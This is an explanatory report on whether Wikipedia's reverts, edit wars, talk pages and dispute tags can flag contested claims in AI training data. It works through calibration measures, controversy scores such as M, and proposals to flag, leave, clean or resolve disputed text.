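# Using Wikipedia edit histories to flag contested claims in AI training data

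## How Wikipedia records disagreement, and what calibration means

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia written and corrected by volunteers, and its software keeps almost every saved version of every article, along with the discussions behind it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text that commonly include Wikipedia, but usually only its finished articles. The older versions and discussions might help to show which statements informed people disagree about, and so which statements a model should assign less confidence to.

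### The life of a disputed sentence

The Wikipedia article on Ilse Maren, a sculptor invented for this example, opens with the sentence "Ilse Maren was born in Riga." The editor who wrote it relied on a parish register. Another editor, who has read Maren's memoir, changes the town to Tartu, the birthplace she gives there. Saving the page creates a revision, a complete stored version of the article.

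The first editor disagrees and puts Riga back. This edit is a revert, meaning that it restores an earlier revision and so undoes the changes made since. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, a bold change followed by a single revert is not a problem and may start a discussion. But the memoir reader restores Tartu, and the first editor restores Riga again. The two are now in an edit war, a run of reverts in which editors keep restoring their own preferred version. Researchers call two editors who have reverted each other on the same article a mutual revert. The controversy score M, which measures how contested an article is, starts from these pairs.

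Being right is no defence under the policy. Its one fixed limit, the three-revert rule, bars an editor from making more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours, whether of the same or different material. Breaking the rule often brings a block of at least 24 hours, and an editor who waits until just after the 24 hours to make a fourth revert can expect much the same treatment. Reverts of obvious vandalism do not count. The limit applies to each person, so a third editor who joins the Riga side can make three more reverts. The limit complicates measuring disagreement by counting reverts, because the count may stop rising when editors reach it, even though they disagree as sharply as before.

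The editors then take the argument to the article's discussion page, called the talk page. One writes that Maren surely knew where she was born; the other replies that her memoir also gets her age wrong. If they still disagree, they can ask an outsider for a third opinion, or open a request for comment to bring in more editors.

Meanwhile, an editor may add a dispute tag, a notice that an article or passage is disputed, biased or unsourced. Some tags cover a whole article or section, but one kind marks a single statement. According to the copy of Wikipedia's guide on Capipedia, this kind is particularly useful where reliable sources support two or more different claims, as in Maren's case. An editor who adds it must also raise the matter on the talk page. Tagging is voluntary, so a missing tag is weak evidence that a claim is undisputed. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) note in *Dynamics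 of Conflicts in Wikipedia* that the highly disputed English articles on Gdansk and euthanasia had no "controversial" tag.

If the reverts continue, an administrator can protect the page, which restricts who may edit it and freezes whichever town the article named at the time.

Editors can settle a dispute in two ways. They may write the disagreement into the article, as in "The parish register gives her birthplace as Riga, her memoir as Tartu." Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which asks for fair representation of significant viewpoints, tends to favor this approach. Or the editors may decide that the register is better evidence and leave "Ilse Maren was born in Riga" exactly as it was before anyone objected.

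Most articles never go through any of this. Yasseri and colleagues, working from a copy of the English Wikipedia from January 2010, put the share that develops smoothly at close to 99%. For the few that do, each step leaves something different behind:

| Step | Trace in the public record | Trace in the current article text |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A revision with its full text, author and time | The new wording, until someone replaces it |
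| Revert | A revision whose text matches an older one | The restored wording only |
| Edit war | A run of such revisions; log entries for any blocks | Whichever version came last |
| Talk-page argument | A separate page with its own history | None |
| Dispute tag | Markup in each revision that carried it; a dated category of disputed articles | The tag, until someone removes it |
| Protection | A log entry | No change to the wording |
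| Settlement | The agreed revision, often with the reasons on the talk page | Both towns, or one |

### Finding reverts in the record

This record is open to anyone. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, publishes complete copies of its sites at least once a month, and the fullest kind includes the text of every revision. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how Wikipedia regulates itself, uses one such copy of the French edition from April 2026, which fills 165 compressed files.

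Researchers usually find reverts in these files by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a text. Identical texts give identical hashes. Suppose revision 1 of Maren's article gives Riga, revision 2 Tartu and revision 3 Riga again, and nothing else changes. Revisions 1 and 3 then share a hash, so revision 3 is the reverting revision and revision 2 is the reverted one. *WPTokens* compares each revision with the 15 before it. Yasseri and colleagues used the same idea with a different fingerprint.

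The method takes little computation and works in any language, but it catches only exact restorations. If the first editor puts Riga back but keeps a date that the other editor corrected in the meantime, the new text matches no earlier version. The hash comparison then misses the edit, although Wikipedia's policy counts a partial reversal as a revert. Wikimedia also has a second method, a tag that marks reverted edits. When the tag was new, Wikimedia staff planned to compare the two methods to see where they differ.

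Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* include a monthly history of page, user and revision events since 2001. Reverting and reverted revisions are already marked in it, so nobody has to start from the raw files. The data needed for a revert-based flag, a mark in training text showing that a claim or document is contested, are free to download.

### How Wikipedia text enters pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) calls these pieces tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the corpus contains "Ilse Maren was born in Riga", training makes "Riga" a more probable continuation of "Ilse Maren was born in". Likewise, "Riga is the capital of Latvia" makes "Latvia" more probable after "Riga is the capital of". Only the claim about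 Maren's birthplace was the subject of an edit war, but the plain text doesn't show this difference.

*Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes the usual steps for turning Wikipedia into training data: download a dump (a published copy of the site's pages, also called a snapshot), discard pages without content, such as redirects, and strip the markup to leave something close to ordinary prose. Most of the history disappears at the download. Wikipedia's database download page labels the file of current revisions, which excludes talk pages and user pages, "this is probably what you want". Stripping the markup can then remove dispute tags too, because they are markup.

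Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers document their data in detail. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023 at the latest. A program removed the markup, and the developers dropped every document of 25 words or fewer. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 2.51 billion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the mix, or 0.04%.

Because that share is so small, flags on Wikipedia articles alone would touch only a tiny part of such a corpus. But the share probably understates Wikipedia's weight in other models. Johnson and colleagues note that developers often weight English Wikipedia heavily, and some save it for the end of pretraining, where they tend to concentrate the sources they trust most. For example, *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open model, lists 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia in the data for the final stage,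 which ran from 13.5 to 15 trillion tokens.

Talk pages are mostly absent because they are available mainly as raw text. Johnson and colleagues found only one-off processed versions, whereas a standard cleaned dataset of articles had more than 100,000 downloads in August 2024 alone. Kandpal and colleagues did work from dumps that include talk pages, but they used only the most recent version of each page, which leaves out the sequence of reverts.

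### What calibration means

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The confidence may be a figure the model states or a probability researchers compute from its outputs. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 80% confidence in each answer. It is well calibrated at that level if eight answers are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only six are.

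The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over all groups b. N is the total number of answers, n(b) is the number in group b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. If a second group has thirty answers, each at 60% confidence, and eighteen are right, its accuracy is also 60% and it has no gap. The ECE for these thirty answers and the ten above is then (10/40) × 20 + (30/40) × 0, or 5 points.

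A model can have a low ECE even if it is overconfident about contested claims and underconfident about settled ones. Suppose it gives ten answers at 80% confidence, five about disputed birthplaces and five about capital cities, and gets three of the birthplaces and all five capitals right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero. But it was 20 points overconfident about the birthplaces and 20 points underconfident about the capitals, and the two errors cancelled. Because a model that treats contested and settled claims alike can get a perfect ECE across all of them, that score is a poor test of a flag meant to tell them apart. Calculating ECE also requires an answer key, which is a problem for claims with no agreed answer.

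### Four reasons to be unsure

A model can have good grounds for doubt without any dispute. Maren's article could supply four different cases.

Her birthplace is a contested claim because informed people or sources disagree about it. A good answer gives both towns and the evidence for each. The number of her works in a Riga museum is a changing fact. It may have been 41 when the model's training text was written and be 43 now, and including a date in the answer removes most of the problem. The name of her first teacher is obscure. One local newspaper printed it and nobody disputes it, but the model is unsure only because the name appears at most once in its training text. Finally, a vandal may have written that she was born on Jupiter, which no informed person believes, and the model should ignore that text.

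These cases call for different behaviour from a model, and they also tend to leave different marks on Wikipedia. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a set of 11,378 question-and-answer pairs, relies on these differences. It uses the number of edits to estimate change over time, the number of reversions to estimate dispute, and page views to estimate popularity. These measures are easy to collect but rough. Editors usually revert vandalism too, so a count of reversions can make a popular target for jokes look like a subject of serious disagreement. Widely read articles may also contain little-known facts.

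It is hard to filter out vandalism without also removing real disagreements. *WPTokens* leaves both reverting and reverted revisions out of its word-by-word comparison of versions, so an act of vandalism and its removal don't appear there. In Maren's case, the same rule would delete the whole exchange over Riga and Tartu, and the remaining revisions would look as if nobody had ever proposed Tartu. The dataset does keep the reverts in a separate table, but someone still has to decide which were part of a dispute and which only removed vandalism.

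Can reverts, edit wars and talk-page arguments be used to identify contested claims reliably enough to flag them in training text? If so, would a model trained on the flagged text learn how much confidence to assign to those claims?

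## Four views on how to treat disputed text

Most proposals for handling disputed text in training data take one of four views: flag the text, leave it alone, clean it, or settle the dispute when a user asks. Their proponents were mostly not arguing with one another. Some never discuss Wikipedia's edit wars, so their reasoning has to be extended to cover Ilse Maren, the invented sculptor whose birthplace editors kept switching between Riga and Tartu.

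### Flag it

The argument for flagging is that the editing process provides information that the finished article doesn't show. Kaffee and Johnson, in *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination*, describe Wikipedia as a community that builds an encyclopedia "through contestation and consensus". They want AI researchers to rely on that continuing work instead of a fixed copy of the articles.

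Kaffee and Johnson's proposal concerns tests rather than training data. Many tests of factual accuracy take their questions from Wikipedia articles that were probably in the model's training data, so a good score may only show that the model memorised the article. Kaffee and Johnson recommend using high-quality articles written after the training data ends. They also recommend using editors' curation decisions to test whether a model can understand and evaluate content. Existing work of this kind uses contradictions within Wikipedia and the positions editors take in discussions.

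Flagging would put the same kind of information into the training text. Kaffee and Johnson don't propose this, but one of their reasons also supports it. Editors have already compared sources and argued about them, so nobody has to pay for new labels. *DYNAMICQA* comes closer to flagging because it uses reverts as a rough measure of how disputable a fact is, although it filters them first because a revert alone doesn't establish a dispute. Johnson and colleagues call for more attention to talk pages as data for AI. They also think it undesirable to leave judgements about the reliability of sources to AI, since on English Wikipedia these result from long discussions and can change as the sources do. A flag would give the model the results of human judgement without requiring it to replace that judgement.

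Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that supplies Wikipedia data to companies and other reusers, already attaches what it calls credibility signals to each article. They include page protection and the editor's experience, and the service lists "more precise training for your LLM" among the suggested uses. For English Wikipedia only, it also provides counts of the tags that mark text as non-neutral or in need of a citation, according to *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*. These counts show that an article has one neutrality tag, for example, but not which sentence prompted it. According to *What are Credibility Signals*, the signals are not judgements of accuracy or truth, so a developer who turned them into a "contested" flag would be adding that interpretation.

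Flagging also conflicts somewhat with Kaffee and Johnson's own proposal. Editors' decisions make good test material partly because developers typically don't train on them. Once a developer has turned a dispute into a flag, it is no longer a clean test, so the developer would have to keep some disputed articles out of training or test the model on disputes that began later.

### Leave it alone

Suppose ten people write about Maren independently, and seven give her birthplace as Riga and three as Tartu. A model that learns to predict these texts does best on average by assigning 70% probability to Riga and 30% to Tartu. If it gave Riga 95%, it would do much worse on the three texts with Tartu, and further training would lower that figure. The trained model would already have the right amount of doubt, so a label would add nothing.

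Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They argue that a badly calibrated model could reduce its prediction error with a simple adjustment to its confidence, and that pretraining should already have captured such "easy wins". They expect good calibration only in base models, which, unlike most chatbots, have had no training after pretraining.

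*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also treats calibration as a natural result of pretraining. It attributes much of the overconfidence that users see to later refinement, when developers adjust their models to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that admits doubt.

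Their remedy is to change the scoring. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If a model assigns Riga a 70% probability and the threshold is 50%, a wrong answer loses one point and the expected score is 0.4. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and the expected score is −2, so the model should answer "I don't know".

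If both papers are right, a developer who wants better-calibrated models should work on the scoring and leave the training text as it is, though neither paper argues against labels.

This reasoning is weaker for contested claims than for ordinary facts. The model reproduces how often people wrote each answer, which may have little to do with the evidence. If forty websites copy Maren's article in a week when it names Riga, Riga becomes more common in the training text, although nobody has learned anything new about her. Kalai and colleagues accept that base models may repeat errors in their training text. Like ECE, their scoring rule needs an answer key, so whoever writes the test must first find out that the question about Maren's birthplace is contested. Edit histories could help with that, which is close to what Kaffee and Johnson have in mind.

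### Clean it

People who favor cleaning worry mainly that a snapshot will contain a bad version of an article, such as the one in which a vandal wrote that Maren was born on Jupiter. They would wait until editors have had time to repair the page.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) proposes two defences against people who deliberately plant bad versions of articles. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a particular page will be copied. Or it could hold the copy back for a period and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. If anyone could make these corrections, an attacker could use the waiting period to remove good text. Neither defence is complete. Review takes longer on quiet articles and in languages with few moderators, and even a trusted moderator may miss a harmful edit that looks valid.

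Wikimedia Enterprise has a similar reason for waiting. It considers a single revision weak evidence, even from the most trusted editor, and holds that trust in an edit can grow only over several revisions. Its data therefore include a revert risk, a program's estimate of how likely editors are to undo an edit. Customers can take the latest version or wait for the next one, depending on how much risk they accept. In one sample record, an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics has a revert risk of 72%. The editor's comment says the edit was an attempt to simplify a cell in the article's summary box, which does not sound like a dispute over facts. A high score may be a good reason to wait even though it is weak evidence that a claim is contested.

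Cleaning could still work well for some contested claims. If Maren's editors eventually include both towns in the article, a developer who waits for a stable version gets text that describes the dispute and needs no flag. But if the editors settle on Riga alone, waiting removes Tartu just as it removes Jupiter. And during a long edit war, there may be no stable version to wait for.

### Settle it at answer time

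Many chatbots can answer a question by searching for documents and using what they find, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. This makes the training text less important, because the chatbot can look up the register and the memoir and report both.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that the right answer depends on why the sources differ. They distinguish five situations and propose a suitable response to each, modelled on what a person would typically do. Applied to Maren, the scheme looks like this:

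| Relation between the sources | What the answer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without raising doubts | Every source calls Maren a sculptor |
| Different but compatible information | Combine it, without presenting a debate | One source mentions her studio in Riga, another her studio in Tartu |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Set out the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | The register gives Riga as her birthplace, the memoir Tartu |
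| Outdated information | Prefer the recent source | An old page gives 41 works in the museum, a new one 43 |
| Misinformation | Disregard the unreliable source | One page has her born on Jupiter |

The scheme requires more information than a simple "contested" flag provides, since a run of reverts could fit any of the last three rows. Retrieval can also pick up new evidence. If someone finds a letter tomorrow that proves Maren was born in Tartu, a search can find it, but a flag in old training text would still mark the claim as contested.

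Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, complain that designers of these systems usually assume every question has one correct answer. The result can be "artificial consensus where genuine disagreement exists". They separate questions of fact from questions of opinion by asking what should happen as the collection of documents, D, grows. Let θ stand for whatever the question is about:

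- For a question of fact, P(θ | D) should concentrate on a single true value, θ*. More evidence removes the uncertainty.
- For a question of opinion, P(θ | D) should approach P_pop(θ), the actual distribution of opinions in the population. More evidence gives a better picture of the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

A system designed only to reduce uncertainty handles the second kind badly. For instance, some search methods drop documents that closely resemble one already chosen. Documents with opposing views often use similar words, so these methods may drop one side.

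Maren's birthplace doesn't fit neatly into either category. She was born in one town, so there is a true value, but more documents may never reveal it. Knowing that 60% of people believe she was born in Riga wouldn't help much either. A reader needs the evidence on each side, which Cattan and colleagues recommend providing. They put a lack of historical consensus in the same category as conflicting opinions.

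Retrieval depends on the search finding both sides. If Maren's memoir exists only on paper and the current Wikipedia article names only Riga, the system will find only Riga. The edit history would show that someone had proposed Tartu. The model must also use what the search returns, even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. *DYNAMICQA* tests whether models do this for disputed facts.

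### Where the views are compatible

A developer can combine several of these measures. Flagging and cleaning work together if the developer calculates the flags from the full history, then trains on a delayed revision. Cleaning first may discard the reverted versions that the flags depend on. Flagging and cleaning can also share data, since Wikimedia Enterprise supplies the revert risk and the neutrality tags with the same revision.

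Flags can also support retrieval. Agrawal and colleagues describe a system in which a language model extracts the opinions in each document and attaches them as metadata before the document enters the search index. A flag from Wikipedia's edit history could be attached the same way. The developer could then update the flag without retraining any model, but it would not help a model that answers without searching.

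Leaving the text alone is easy to combine with retrieval but harder to combine with cleaning, because cleaning changes the spread of answers the model is supposed to reproduce. That change is an improvement when cleaning removes Jupiter and probably a loss when it removes Tartu. Anyone who trusts the spread of answers would presumably consider flags unnecessary, and harmful only if they made the model less confident in correct answers.

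### Five points of disagreement

1. Do reverts, edit wars and talk-page arguments find disputes? If they mostly find vandalism and popular articles, flagging fails at the start. The other three views don't need these signals to find disputes.

2. Can anyone tie the signals to a particular claim? Maren's article may contain fifty sentences that nobody has ever challenged. A flag on the whole article could teach a model to doubt that she was a sculptor.

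3. Does a fight between editors mean that there is real doubt? Two stubborn people can fight over a settled fact, and a question that divides specialists may sit undisturbed in an article nobody edits. *WPTokens* separates reverts from other edits because a revert takes a single click and may not come from the same social process as a change someone makes after reading. The more of this fighting is noise, the better the case for cleaning it away.

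4. What does a model learn from text that contradicts itself? Leaving the text alone makes sense if the model's confidence follows the balance of informed opinion. It makes much less sense if the model simply adopts the answer that appears most often.

5. Does a flag change what the model learns? A model might ignore the mark, or it might learn to add a cautious phrase to its answers while remaining just as confident in Riga.

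There is almost no direct evidence on the last point. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model with flags from edit histories and measured its calibration. *PEER* (2022) trained a language model on Wikipedia's edit history, but the goal was to plan and make edits. It used editors' comments as stand-ins for plans and explanations, and filtered out low-quality edits.

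The closest work is probably *It's All Training* (2026), which uses an artificial training set called SYNTH. The written-out reasoning in SYNTH marks individual claims as confident or uncertain, and the paper tests whether models trained on it use these marks in a calibrated way. However, the marks come with the synthetic text, not from people who disagreed about the claims. *WPTokens* could supply the reverts from French Wikipedia for an experiment with real disputes, but it leaves out talk pages, so the editors' reasons would have to come from elsewhere.

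## Whether reverts and talk pages pick out disputed articles

A flag based on edit histories is useful only if reverts, edit wars or talk-page arguments lead to articles that contain disputes. Researchers have been trying to find such articles since at least 2007. Most of their methods count things in an article's history, ignoring the meaning of the text, and turn the counts into a score or a yes-or-no label for the whole article.

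### Early methods

In 2007, Aniket Kittur and colleagues trained a program to predict how often a dispute tag had appeared in an article's history. The program used simple statistics about the page and learned from example articles how much weight to give each one. *Identifying controversial articles in Wikipedia* (Sepehri Rad and Barbosa, 2012) describes the method in a comparison of five detectors. Kittur's group tried 30 statistics and found seven that mattered most, and the number of reverts was not one of them. Four of the seven concern the talk page: its revisions, its minor edits, the number of people who have written on it, and its revisions by anonymous editors. The other three are the article's own revisions, editors and anonymous revisions.

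Vuong, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *On Ranking Controversies in Wikipedia*, looked at deletions instead. Their Basic model compares the words that editors deleted from one another with the words they wrote:

C = Σ d(i, j) / Σ o(i)

Here d(i, j) is the number of each other's words that editors i and j deleted, and o(i) is the number of words that editor i wrote. If the editors of Ilse Maren's article wrote 1,000 words and deleted 50 of one another's, C is 0.05.

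Vuong's group also proposed two models that score the editors as well as the articles. A fight counts more towards the article's score if the people involved rarely fight. It counts more towards the editors' scores if the article is otherwise quiet. Each set of scores depends on the other, so the program updates them in turn until they settle. If the memoir reader picks fights on every page, their fight over Maren's article should add less to its score. These models beat the Basic model on a collection of 19,456 articles.

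This would be a good way to tell a disputed subject from a quarrelsome editor, but it is hard to use across all of Wikipedia. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa tried it on 480 articles from many fields. To score the editors, they needed the other articles those editors had worked on, and then the editors of those articles. Even a reduced version grew to 85,015 articles and 241,586 editors, and they never got final scores from it. Vuong's group had worked on articles about religion, where the same editors often meet.

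Brandes, Kenis and colleagues (2009), in *Network Analysis of Collaboration Structure in Wikipedia*, tracked who deleted and restored whose words. Suppose the first editor writes "Riga", the memoir reader deletes it, and a third editor puts it back. This counts as disagreement between the third editor and the memoir reader, and as agreement between the third editor and the first. Adding up such actions gives a network of all the article's editors. A measure called bipolarity, between 0 and 1, estimates how neatly they divide into two camps that undo each other's work. The article on telephone tapping scored very high, while the one on Tropical Storm Alberto scored very low, although its editors also deleted plenty of one another's text.

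Counting words overstates the seriousness of vandalism and understates that of small factual disputes. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, checked one of the disputes that Vuong's group had reported, in the article on podcasts. One of the supposed opponents had edited the article only once, pasting in its text repeatedly until it was 20 times as long, and the other had just removed the repeated text. In Maren's case, each switch between Riga and Tartu deletes a single word, so 20 rounds of the edit war would delete fewer words than one vandal can paste in a few seconds.

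### How the controversy score M works

Sumi and colleagues based their controversy score M on reverts alone. The steps for one article are:

1. Find the reverts by comparing hashes.
2. For each revert, list two people: the reverter, who restored the older text, and the reverted editor, who made the first edit after that text.
3. Discard reverts in which the two are the same person.
4. Keep only pairs of editors who have each reverted the other at least once.
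5. Give each pair a weight equal to the number of edits that the less active of the two has made to this article.
6. Leave out the pair with the largest weight, and add up the weights of the rest.
7. Multiply the sum by E, the number of editors who have taken part in any mutual revert.

As a formula:

M = E × Σ min(N(d), N(r))

N(d) and N(r) are how many edits the reverted editor and the reverter have made to the article. The sum covers all pairs of editors who have reverted each other, except the pair with the largest weight.

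Suppose editors A, B and C have made 200, 150 and 10 edits to an article, and A has mutual reverts with both B and C. The pair A–B has a weight of 150 and the pair A–C has a weight of 10. Three people have taken part, so E is 3. The method leaves out the heaviest pair, A–B, so the score is 3 × 10, or 30. Counting both pairs would give 3 × 160, or 480.

Published accounts differ on E. The 2011 paper and a later one from the same group, by Yasseri and colleagues, define it as the number of editors who ever took part in a mutual revert. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the total number of editors. If 40 people had edited the article in the example, this definition would give 400 instead of 30. The narrower definition is probably right, since Sepehri Rad and Barbosa also read E that way, but anyone who borrows a published cutoff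 should check which definition it uses.

Leaving out the heaviest pair greatly lowers M for small disputes. The original edit war over Maren's birthplace had only one pair of opponents, so M is zero no matter how many times they reverted each other. If a third editor joined the Riga side and exchanged reverts with the memoir reader, there would be two pairs. If the first editor had made 12 edits, the memoir reader 9 and the newcomer 5, the pairs would weigh 9 and 5, and M would be 3 × 5, or 15. The usual cutoff for a controversial article is 1,000. With these two pairs, M would pass it only if the less active editor in the lighter pair had made at least 334 edits to the article.

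M also never falls, apart from small changes when a different pair becomes the heaviest. Yasseri and colleagues plotted it against the number of edits and found three patterns. In some articles M climbs steeply and then levels off as the editors reach agreement. In others the fighting never stops, and in a small group quiet periods alternate with new fights. An article whose editors settled their disputes ten years ago can therefore have the same M as one whose editors are fighting today. The recent growth of M would be more useful as a flag than the total. Chhabra, Kaur and Iyengar (2020) kept more of the detail by analysing the conflicts in 1,208 controversial articles as sequences of edits.

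### What the filters remove

These steps are needed because a plain count of reverts works badly. Sumi and colleagues began with 40 hand-picked articles, half of them highly controversial and half not. Counting restored texts, they found 1,754 reverts in the article on Benjamin Franklin, which developed peacefully, and 489 in the one on pumpkins. The article on the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Korea and Japan claim, had 1,039, and the one on Gdańsk had 664. A cutoff high enough to exclude Franklin would miss both disputes.

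General editing activity is no better a guide. Across the English articles that Yasseri and colleagues scored, M had a correlation of only −0.03 with the average time between edits and 0.05 with how strongly edits cluster in bursts.

Vandalism accounts for much of the difference between Franklin and the Liancourt Rocks. A vandal usually makes a few edits before somebody blocks the account. Many vandals never revert anyone, so counting only mutual reverts excludes them. If a vandal and another editor do revert each other, the formula weights the pair by the edit count of the less active editor, which may be two or three. These rules also discount most of the work of bots, the automated accounts that clean up after vandals. But the formula doesn't distinguish bots from people, so two bots that kept undoing each other's edits would look like two experienced editors in a serious dispute unless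 someone removed them from the data first.

The filter for vandals is also weaker than it looks, because each vandal who gets into a mutual revert adds one to E. Suppose the example with editors A, B and C also included ten vandals, each with two edits and a mutual revert with A. Their ten pairs would add only 20 to the sum, bringing it to 30. But E would rise from 3 to 13, so M would go from 30 to 390, even though the dispute between the real editors hadn't changed. This may be one reason why vandalism is so common among articles with low scores. Sumi and colleagues estimate that at an M of about 200 there is as much vandalism as pure edit warring.

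Self-reverts are common enough to matter, but they are easier to deal with because the program only has to compare two user names. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) followed newcomers to the English Wikipedia who had asked a mentor a question. Of the article edits these newcomers made in a 14-day period, 12,666 were reverted within 48 hours, 1,375 of them (about 11%) by the newcomer. The median time to a self-revert was one minute, compared with 105 minutes when another editor did the reverting, and 83% of self-reverts came within ten minutes. Most were people fixing a small slip or undoing a test edit.

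Wikipedia tags reverted edits, but the tag doesn't record who reverted the edit or when. To identify the reverter, Zhou and colleagues searched each page's history for a later revision that restored an older version or used the undo function. They found a match for 98.6% of the 16,381 tagged article edits. A developer who wanted revert-based flags could combine the tag with page histories in the same way, and would pick up some reverts that a comparison of hashes misses.

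Speed may not be a reliable filter, because a quick revert could easily be either clean-up or a sign of disagreement. Some vandalism detectors assume that editors undo offensive edits much faster than ordinary ones. But Sumi and colleagues point out in their review that Brandes had earlier used quick reactions between editors as a sign that they disagree. Someone who is angry about Maren's birthplace may watch the article as closely as someone who looks out for vandals.

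The last filter, which drops the heaviest pair, is meant to remove personal quarrels, but it only partly succeeds. Yasseri and colleagues found that in many articles, and for long stretches of their history, the five most combative pairs accounted for more than half of M.

### How well M agrees with human judgement

To test the score, Sumi and colleagues drew random samples of 30 English articles at different levels of M and judged by hand whether each was controversial. They then estimated how many controversial articles lay above each level.

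| Level of M | Judged controversial, out of 30 | All articles above this level | Estimated controversial articles above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 (27%) | 44,037 | 24,000 |
| 180 | 15 (50%) | 26,912 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 18 (60%) | 11,732 | 9,000 |
| 5,600 | 29 (97%) | 4,314 | 4,000 |
| 31,000 | 29 (97%) | 1,368 | 1,000 |

A high M is a reliable sign of an edit war, but lower scores are less reliable. If a developer flagged every article above 1,000, about three in four flags would be right, but they would miss roughly 15,000 of the 24,000 controversial articles that score above 50. Lowering the cutoff to 50 would catch those but also flag about another 17,000 articles that aren't controversial. These figures are rough, because a result of 18 in a sample of 30 is compatible with a true share between about 42% and 75%.

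The estimate that close to 99% of articles develop peacefully comes from the same kind of count. Around 24,000 controversial articles out of three million is 0.8%. Yasseri and colleagues, using a slightly later copy of Wikipedia, found about 12,000 articles with an M above 1,000 out of 3.2 million. They had first set aside articles with fewer than 1,000 characters or fewer than 100 edits as evidently free of conflict. Maren's article would probably have been set aside too, and if not, its two-person edit war would have scored zero. So the 99% estimate shows that large edit wars are rare, but not how many articles contain a small dispute over a single fact.

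Disputed articles are rare, but many people read them. According to Sepehri Rad and Barbosa, about 9% of the most visited articles in 2010 were on Wikipedia editors' list of controversial subjects. People probably ask chatbots about many of the same subjects, so flags on 1% of articles could affect far more than 1% of answers.

In a second check, Sumi and colleagues looked at Czech, English, Hungarian, Persian and Spanish. They ranked the articles in each language by several measures and counted how many of the top 30 were controversial. The average in the last column covers all five languages.

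| Measure | English, out of 30 | Hungarian, out of 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 27 | 4 | 61% |
| Number of reverts | 29 | 27 | 85% |
| Number of mutual reverts | 29 | 28 | 92% |
| Sum of weights only | 26 | 23 | 87% |
| Sum of weights × E | 28 | 29 | 94% |
| M, without the heaviest pair | 28 | 30 | 95% |
| Number of dispute tags | 30 | 24 | 89% |

In English, almost any measure works at the very top of the list, even the number of edits. The measures differ more in the other languages, where a simple count of mutual reverts achieves most of the full measure's accuracy. Weighting the pairs by activity did worse than that count until the researchers also multiplied by E. Dropping the heaviest pair then gained only two more correct articles out of 150, and it sets the score of every two-person dispute to zero. That may be worthwhile for someone listing Wikipedia's greatest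 edit wars, but a developer looking for contested claims would probably do better to keep the pair.

In both checks, "controversial" means roughly that a person looking at the article's history can see a serious fight. Neither check measured whether specialists disagree about anything in the article.

### M and its rivals on the same articles

The top 30 articles are easy cases, so Sepehri Rad and Barbosa tested the methods on a more ordinary selection. They took 240 articles at random from the editors' list of controversial subjects and 240 peaceful ones. The peaceful articles were of high or middling quality, had never been on the list and had never carried a dispute tag. For each scoring method, they chose the cutoff that best separated the two groups.

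| Method | Overall accuracy | Disputed articles found | Peaceful articles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure classifier | 84% | 86% | 83% |
| Kittur's page statistics | 75% | 86% | 63% |
| M | 67% | 55% | 76% |
| Talk-page revisions alone | 64% | 42% | 85% |
| Vuong's Basic model | 60% | 83% | 36% |
| Article revisions alone | 57% | 46% | 68% |
| Bipolarity | 56% | 57% | 49% |

Bipolarity did barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time with equal numbers of each kind. Controversial articles are more bipolar than featured ones on average, but the scores vary so much within each group that they help little in classifying a single article. M missed almost half of the disputed articles. This fits the pattern in the hand-checked samples, where M is dependable for the biggest disputes but mediocre for smaller ones.

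The structure classifier, which performed best, first estimates whether each pair of editors is on good or bad terms. It learns to do this from votes in the elections for Wikipedia's administrators, where editors openly support or oppose one another. It then builds a network of these relations for each article and learns which network patterns go with controversy, such as different mixes of friendship and hostility among groups of three editors. The result is impressive, but Sepehri Rad and Barbosa had developed this method themselves with colleagues and tested it on a set of articles from that earlier work, so an independent test might show weaker performance.

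With a tenth of the training data, or about 43 articles, the structure classifier and Kittur's statistics both reached about 75% accuracy. A developer could label a new set of that size by hand and train on it. The structure classifier would be harder to transfer to a small Wikipedia, because it also needs a record of elections.

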